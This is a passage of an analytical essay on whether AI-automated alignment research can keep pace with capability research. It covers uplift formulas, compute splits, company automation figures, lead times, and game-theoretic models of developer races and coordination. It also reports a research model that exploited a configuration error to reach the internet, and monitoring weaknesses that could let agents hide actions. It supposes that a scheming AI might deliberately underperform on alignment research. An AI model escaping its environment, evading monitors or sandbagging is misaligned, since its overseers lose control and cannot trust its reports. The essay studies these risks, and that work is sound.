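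This is reassuring if alignment gets harder in step with the strength of the systems, but less so if what matters is how often a new method removes something that oversight relies on. If that now happens about once a year, as in the earlier example, it would happen more than five times a year if algorithmic research ran 5.3 times as fast. If alignment researchers would need seven months to deal with each removal without AI, they would need 3.2 months with an uplift of 2.2, and would face about 17 months of work every year. To keep up while taking the removals one at a time, they would need an uplift of about 3.1, with AI doing 75% of their work. Several teams could work in parallel, but each would need its own people for the part AI can't do.

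Developers also choose how to divide computing power between the two kinds of research. According to Mint, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. It is unclear what the figures cover, because Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the work as safety monitoring, which would include watching agents as well as finding ways to align them.

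Assume that the speed of AI research is proportional to the computing power behind it, and that an equal split makes AI ten times as fast as people in both fields. With AI's shares of the work still at 90% and 60%, the division of computing power has the following effect:

| Computing power for alignment | Time for alignment work | Time for capability work |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.4 months | 1.8 months |
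| 12% | 3.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 50% | 2.8 months | 2.3 months |
| 64% | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 80% | 2.6 months | 3.9 months |

With 12% of the computing power, alignment would take 2.5 months even if AI did all of the work, so better automation alone could not close the gap. Raising alignment's share from 50% to 80% saves only about four days of alignment work, because people are the bottleneck at that point, and it helps mostly by delaying capability research. Research speed probably isn't proportional to computing power, since the thousandth agent on a problem is likely to repeat what others have tried. That would make a small alignment budget less damaging than the table suggests.

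### Why capability research may be easier to automate

An AI agent makes progress most easily when it can try something, see a score and try again. To compare its models on a task of this kind, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup.

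Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, so we shouldn't expect real training runs to speed up as much. The figure of 52 also can't be used as *s* in the formula, because it measures how fast the finished code runs, not how fast research proceeds. The result does show how quickly AI has improved at work with a fixed goal and a reliable score.

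In much capability research, agents can pursue measurable scores, such as how well a network predicts text, how many problems a model solves or how much a training run costs. Agents can pursue scores in alignment research too, and Chen and colleagues' agents did it well, but people had to choose and validate the benchmarks first. Much of the rest of alignment research consists of the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise.

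*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests a more specific reason. Agents learn well from tasks whose outcomes people can observe safely, and alignment research may have few such tasks. A developer can safely train a model with a new optimiser and look at the result, but can't safely test whether Agent 2 would seize power by giving it the chance.

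Failure also has worse consequences in alignment research. A failed capability experiment wastes some computing power, and researchers can then try something else, but if they wrongly conclude that a very capable system is aligned, they may not be able to try again.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research combined these points into a more general argument. Capability research can ultimately be judged by fairly objective measures, such as revenue from AI and, later, the world's production of chips and electricity, while alignment can be judged only by humans, who may be wrong. The commenter concluded that capability research may be easier to automate as a matter of logic or mathematics, and that no amount of effort on automated alignment research could lower the risk that this is true. The commenter also argued that, because nobody has an agreed way to estimate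 the risk, the people who worry about it least will push ahead fastest, and that only laws or strong social norms could prevent this. Carlsmith basically agreed, replying that it was very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate.

The argument that automated research will speed up capabilities more than alignment is stronger on the consequences of failure than on feedback. Revenue arrives slowly and depends on much besides research, so it gives an agent little help in choosing between two experiments. The agent needs measures that are quick and easy to run, and researchers can build some of those for alignment too. Even with such measures, though, developers may not recover from a misaligned system that is more capable than they are, whereas they can recover from a failed product.

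New training methods make the difference larger. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer architecture, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work, so Anthropic thinks Claude could keep accelerating research even if it never learned to choose good research directions.

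Aligning a system after a removal may need the rarer kind of progress. An automated search can find method B without anyone understanding why it works, but building a reliable translator for the resulting systems requires some understanding of how they reason. AI could therefore automate the discovery of method B while people still had to supply the main idea for aligning the systems it produces. If Agent 1 were scheming, the gap would widen further, because it would have a reason to hold back on alignment research but not on capabilities.

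### Why the gap may be smaller

Much alignment work is ordinary engineering, such as writing and debugging code, preparing data and running experiments. An agent that can speed up training code can also speed up the code for an audit. Some alignment work also benefits from quantity. Thousands of attempts to get past a monitor can help a developer test it even if most are mediocre, while a thousand mediocre ideas for improving a large training run would mostly use up computing power.

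Many alignment experiments are also small, like the half-hour training runs of Chen and colleagues' agents. Someone with a new idea for training the largest models can test it on a small model with little compute, but eventually has to test it at full scale.

Capability research may lose some of its feedback advantage over alignment research as systems improve. Once a system can handle most tasks that take a person a week, testing whether a new version is better requires longer and harder tasks, which take longer to run. Researchers then have to speed up the tests or find a quick substitute for them. They won't face this problem everywhere, because perplexity already serves as a quick measure for pretraining, and a change that only makes the same model more efficient to run needs no new test of ability.

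Ordinary science also needs conceptual thinking. As an example, a participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay cited two very different measurements of how long a chemical signal lasts in the brain. The participant thought they differed because one experiment rested on a wrong assumption that the researchers might never have noticed they were making. Companies want AI that can notice such assumptions, so they have a commercial reason to make it good at the conceptual work that alignment also needs.

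Carlsmith accepted this, but pointed out that biologists could probably settle such a question with another experiment, which is not always possible in alignment. The participant also raised a worry that applies directly to Agent 1. The developer's staff can usually check a claim by Agent 1 that its plan for method B is missing something, but not a claim that nothing is missing.

Better AI systems help both kinds of research. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher, but that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". The formula supports this caution, because if each new generation of AI only works faster, without taking over a larger share of alignment work, most of the benefit goes to the field where people do less of the work.

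### What the companies have measured

Conitzer thinks AI already seems to greatly speed up the creation of the next model, even though people still carry out some of the steps. Companies have published several relevant figures, but these are hard to convert into an estimate of the speedup.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on work they would have been doing anyway. In the formula, an uplift of 4 means that AI does about 83% of the work if it works ten times as fast as people. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

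METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about an earlier survey, in the risk report that Anthropic published in February. It found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and criticised the number of people asked, the coarse questions and their framing. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. The formula supports this objection, since AI that does 80% of the work at ten times human speed already makes research 3.6 times as fast.

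In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that runs from AL0 (work done without AI) to AL5 (work AI does entirely on its own). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Anthropic judged the level of its work from Slack messages and other internal records. By August, 26% of its AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

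These levels describe how AI takes part in a task, but not how much time it saves. If AI does 90% of a task at AL4, half of a task at AL3 and nothing below that, its overall share is about 55%, and the uplift is 2 if AI is ten times as fast as people. If AI instead does 80% of a task at AL3, the uplift is about 3. The index is therefore consistent with a wide range of speedups. Business Today reports that Anthropic also acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to judge AI-generated work.

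By OpenAI's count, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the company's public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Running time is a poor measure of results, however. If an hour of agent work were worth an hour of human work, the organisation would be producing about 4.1 times as much as its people alone. If it were worth a fifth of that, the figure would be 1.6.

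People still steer much of this work. In the six months before OpenAI's report, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. It doubts that overall progress will match such figures, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time, another example of Amdahl's law.

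Anthropic has tried to measure how well models choose what to do next in research. It selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had followed an unhelpful direction, showed models only the earlier part of the session, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared their answers with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 did better than the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. In 127 moments when the human had chosen well, by contrast, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. People still seem to contribute most when their judgement is good, but it is hard to tell beforehand when that will be.

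### Measuring both kinds of research on one scale

None of these figures compares alignment research with capability research. Anthropic's poll and index cover its research as a whole. OpenAI classifies its agents' work by stage, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, but doesn't separate alignment work from capabilities work. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that the available information depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

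Anthropic already classifies its research by level of automation and its computing power by whether it is used for safety work. If it combined the two classifications, outsiders could see whether Claude leads a smaller share of safety research than of other research. That would help show whether *f* is lower for alignment, but it would not give the uplift.

Uplift in the two fields could be compared by timing researchers on similar tasks with and without AI, instead of asking them to guess how much faster it makes them. But it is hard to decide when an alignment task is finished. A researcher trying to make training cheaper can stop when the cost falls, while one trying to show that Agent 2 is safe stops when reviewers accept the argument, and the reviewers may be wrong. If AI lets people finish alignment projects four times as fast, but half of the results contain unnoticed errors, the real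 uplift is closer to two, and the measured uplift would overstate how well alignment was keeping pace.

A careful study would also mostly measure work on systems that people already understand, because removals are so rare that few would occur during it. Even if it found equal uplifts for alignment and capability research on systems trained with method A, the developer would still have no estimate of how long Agent 1 would need for method B.

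## What developers do when the aligned successor costs more

Even if Agent 1 learns in time how to align systems trained with method B, the developer still has to use the solution. Premise 6 is that the aligned successor is cheap enough for developers to choose it.

### Copying what an unaligned system would do

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) named the idea behind much of his case for keeping aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which they can later use for any purpose.

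Suppose people with aligned systems hold 99% of the world's resources and unaligned systems hold 1%. If the unaligned systems grow fastest by building chip factories, people can have their own systems build chip factories too. Both sides then grow at the same rate, and people keep their 99%. They don't need to know the best strategy themselves, as long as their systems are as good as the unaligned ones at finding and carrying it out.

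Method B can remove that condition. The table assumes that the aligned side starts with 99% of resources and the unaligned side with 1%, and that in each generation the aligned side's resources grow by a fixed fraction less than the unaligned side's.

| Aligned side's disadvantage per generation | Share after 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
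| 20% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 91% | 53% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 93% | 9% | practically zero |
| 90% | 91% | 9% | practically zero | practically zero |

The last row matches the earlier example of a developer who stays with method A. If everyone with aligned systems stayed with it, they would hold about half of all resources after two generations and 9% after three. The real decline would be slower, because a system ten times as strong probably doesn't increase its owner's resources ten times as fast. By contrast, a 2% disadvantage does very little harm even over twenty generations.

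Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. A comment on his post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, groups several of them by cause. Three arise because goals that are easy to check have an advantage: it is easier to build AI systems that pursue them (number 1 on the list), to build institutions that pursue them (number 3), and to coordinate people around simple goals (number 9). All three apply to method B. The developer can measure Agent 2's score on a coding test in an afternoon, but can't measure whether Agent 2 is trying to help. A company can check its revenue more easily than its safety, and investors who want growth can agree on a plan sooner than people who must first agree on how much safety is enough.

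Other failures on the list would remain even if aligned successors cost nothing extra. For example, people need to survive to decide what they want, and others may persuade them to want something else. According to the comment, Jessica Taylor's original argument also requires the contest to be zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is the other's gain. Threats to destroy things can break that condition.

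In the discussion of the post, Christiano added a failure that comes closest to premise 6. Even if researchers understand alignment, many people may not use it, and may hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. Strategy-stealing protects only the share held by people who use aligned systems. If a third of the 99% went to developers who skipped alignment, even perfect copying would preserve a share of 66%.

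Wei Dai raised a disadvantage other than computing expense. If a corrigible system respects its user's mistakes, it will do worse than a system that simply pursues a goal, especially when unaligned systems can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that the user's relevant wish is broad, something like making money while keeping control of the company that makes it. The finished system would know as much as unaligned systems about which resources are useful, so the user's ignorance of business need not hold it back.

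In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, Carlsmith distinguished the disadvantage of having to point an AI at a goal from the disadvantage of the goal itself. A rule against certain acts is part of the goal, and following it may be a disadvantage. If Agent 2 refuses to break into a competitor's computers and the competitor's system doesn't, the developer loses something even if Agent 1 has removed any disadvantage from technical alignment.

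### How long a lead lasts

A developer that is ahead can accept some delay without losing its lead. If its lead is six months and it finishes alignment half a month late in each generation, it uses up the lead in twelve generations, and real leads seem to be shorter than six months.

Epoch AI combines results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

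Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points. The lag can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

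| Lead | Length | Generations it covers at half a month's delay each | At two months' delay each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model at the top of the index | 7 weeks | 3 | None |
| OpenAI's o1 | Just over 3 months | 6 | 1 |
| Closed over open models, general ability | 4 months | 8 | 2 |
| Closed over open models, cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | 12–14 | 3 |

The four-month figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The eight-point difference also suggests a longer lag, because Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take about seven months.

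The differences among the large closed developers are small. In Epoch's table from spring 2026, the best listed models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other, and the margins of error of the highest and lowest overlapped. At 14 points a year, that gap is three to four months of progress.

These figures all describe released models. A company's real lead can last longer than its model stays at the top of the index, because the company may have a much stronger unreleased model or may replace the top model with another of its own. The figures also measure results, not methods. A rival could match Agent 2's scores without method B, or know method B but lack the hardware to use it.

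Reasoning models are a good recent example of rivals catching up with a new training method. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open one, R1, four months later, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place among reasoning models at the end of March 2025, six and a half months after OpenAI's release. R1 made headlines, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work. It says the open models of summer 2026, by contrast, can do many of the same coding tasks as the leading closed ones.

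By that example, a developer that discovers method B and sells a product made with it has perhaps four to seven months before competitors have something similar. Agent 1's technique for method B took seven months in the earlier illustration, so waiting for it once could use up the developer's whole lead.

### Two developers and a button

A developer may worry about falling behind, but it would also suffer from a catastrophe that it helped to cause. Conitzer models this choice as a game between two players, each of whom can start recursive self-improvement or hold back. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1, and the other gains nothing from it. Starting also causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally. Conitzer considers two extreme cases. In one, the damage doubles if both players start. In the other, a second start adds no risk, because self-improvement either always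 ends in disaster or never does, whoever begins it.

| What the players do | Your payoff if risks add up | Your payoff if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only you start | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only the other starts | −*r* | −*r* |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

If risks add up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. Each player therefore does better by starting if *r* is below 1 and by holding back if it is above 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative when *r* is above 1/2. When *r* is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does better by starting but both would prefer that neither had. At *r* = 3/4, for example, both start and each loses 1/2. At *r* = 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2, so there is no dilemma. At *r* = 3/2, starting hurts the player who does it, so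 only a player who misjudged the risk would start.

If a second player starting adds no further risk, there is no Prisoner's Dilemma at any value of *r*. When *r* is below 1, both players start and both gain. When *r* is above 1, each player does best by matching the other. Holding back avoids the risk if the other player also holds back, but if the other starts, starting too brings the benefit at no added risk. Both holding back and both starting are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who catch a stag only if everyone cooperates.

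Conitzer compares the situation to two neighbours who share a house, both like candles, and suspect that the walls are very flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But both may light one anyway, because a fire started by the other would burn their rooms too. He thinks people could drift into this equilibrium out of habit if the candles used to be small and harmless.

At *r* = 3/2, starting is worthwhile for a player if the chance that the other player starts is above one third. A developer that thinks its rival has an even chance of starting would therefore start too, although both would be worse off for it.

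Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the two extremes. The game can cover this if a second start adds some fraction of *r*. With a fraction of one half, the game changes character twice as the risk rises:

| Damage *r* | Risks add up fully | A second start adds half | Risks don't add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and gain |
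| 3/2 | Neither starts | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt |

The distinction matters for policy because promises do little without enforcement in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by breaking them. In a Stag Hunt, each player wants to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to, so good information about what the other is doing may be enough.

### Putting a price on alignment

Conitzer's game is about whether to start at all, but a small change makes it fit premise 6. Suppose both developers will build a successor, and each chooses whether to align it first. Aligning reduces that developer's benefit by a fraction *c* and removes its contribution to the risk.

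If risks add up, a developer gains by aligning whenever *c* is less than *r*, whatever its rival does. A developer that expects damage of 0.2 will give up as much as a fifth of the benefit to avoid it, while one that expects damage of 0.01 will give up only a hundredth. All developers will therefore align only if *c* is below the smallest damage any of them expects. Each developer counts only the damage it would suffer itself, so a company that would bear a small part of a disaster will give up less for safety than its customers or neighbours would want.

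If a second developer skipping alignment adds no further risk, then a developer has no reason to accept any overhead once its rival skips. A developer gains by aligning only if the chance that its rival skips is below 1 − *c*/*r*. With *r* at one half and an overhead of 2%, aligning is the better choice unless the developer is more than 96% sure that its rival will skip. With an overhead of 30%, that threshold falls to 40%. A lower overhead therefore makes an agreement to align much sturdier, because each developer will still align when it has more doubt about the other.

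The model leaves out the harm of losing a race. If a developer that aligns first loses customers to a competitor that doesn't, each unit of suspicion costs more and the thresholds fall.

### Whether companies will put their AI researchers on alignment

The safety plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others include a stage at which AI systems do much of the alignment research. Sceptics doubt that the companies will follow through. The companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small share of them to alignment, and the simplest forecast is that they will divide their AI researchers in the same way. When the first company reaches that stage, the next will probably be only a few months behind, so the leader can still cite competition as a reason to press ahead, as it does now.

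Companies can answer that today's systems are not dangerous enough to justify a change, and that they will change when the systems are. Sceptics reply that a company that intends to put safety first later could show it by doing so now. A better answer is that a fixed share of research may be enough. If 5% of a company's research goes to alignment, the AI systems doing that work also become more capable as alignment becomes harder. Whether that is enough depends on how much of each kind of research AI can do. Under the estimates given earlier, alignment fell well behind even with 12% of the computing power.

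The first evidence of 2026 supported the sceptics. In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. That position is reasonable for one company in a race, but it would also make premise 6 fail, since hardly any company has had a long lead in recent years.

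In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. According to the statement, each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on its own, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it resumed on 1 October, after teams of its own agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI used the pause, which lasted less than a month, mainly to secure its systems against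 escape. METR and Redwood Research later reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

### From a September essay to a six-week delay

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside companies and for coordination on the pace of development. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles, and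 noted that in theory the companies could slow down whenever they liked.

The companies signed a voluntary accord on self-policing at the White House on 29 September. Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks between the two parts.

Alongside the second essay, Anthropic put off pre-training its next flagship model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained the next generation, and that no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic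 would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Six weeks is almost as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index, so this was a considerable sacrifice. It is also the best evidence against the sceptics, because a company moved research staff towards alignment and safety before a disaster forced it to. But Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Moreover, the staff who moved were human, whereas the sceptics are asking about the far larger amount of AI labour.

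Investors didn't object to the delay. Shares in Anthropic, which had listed eleven days earlier, rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but a broker had recommended them and an important index had added them the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. UA.News' Chinese version also cites Semafor's editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down suits the companies because each new model costs far more than the last and investors want to see a route to profit. If he is right, delay may cost a company less than the race suggests, at least when its rivals delay too.

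Amodei wants Congress to make other developers delay. His proposals include risk assessments before each training run, audits by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help develop the next one. It could not use the model for any capability research in the first 14 days after training. Limited exceptions would allow safety and alignment work.

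In the example, the developer could have Agent 2 work on aligning Agent 3 for two or three months before helping to make it more capable. This would cover at least half of a four-month oversight lag, and because every company under the law would have to do the same, none would fall behind the others. But if each generation were delayed by the full two or three months, these companies would lose a four-month lead over open models from elsewhere in one or two generations. The actual delay would be shorter, because older models could continue to do capability research in the meantime.

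OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered within hours by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate safeguards at one level before moving to the next, beginning with evidence that people can see and understand what its model is doing. They wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence than human control, but they did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

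David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also opposed slowing down. If rivals agree among themselves to slow down, a court might also treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

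### Free alignment or an agreement

One conclusion from this record is that alignment must add almost no overhead. Companies have publicly agreed that development should slow and have signed an accord that nobody enforces. OpenAI paused training for less than a month, and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. The median lead is seven weeks, and the least worried developer decides how much overhead is too much. Anyone who expects this to continue should want, as Christiano did, aligned successors that are as competitive as unaligned ones, because no agreement will offset a disadvantage.

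Aligning a successor after a removal takes research time, human review and often extra computing power for monitoring, and no experiment so far suggests that a method nobody has studied would need none of these. Dai argued in 2019 that if copying unaligned strategies wouldn't give people most of what they want, or if making it possible is too hard, it would make more sense to seek a lead large enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or to get the world's governments to coordinate. Leads that large haven't existed lately, which leaves coordination.

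Carlsmith is more hopeful about coordination when a race makes everyone worse off, because then everyone has a reason to stop it. He contrasts this with a competitor that values speed or growth for its own sake, which has nothing to gain from an agreement. Rival AI companies are mostly in the first situation. An unaligned system trained with method B might be in the second, so developers have to reach an agreement before they train one.

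The evidence favours some coordination, but how much depends on how long alignment delays each generation. Suppose the leading closed developers agree to align every successor, and start four months ahead of everyone else. If alignment delays each generation by half a month, the agreement could last eight generations before an outsider caught up. With a two-month delay, it would last two, and the developers would need to bring the makers of open models into it almost immediately.
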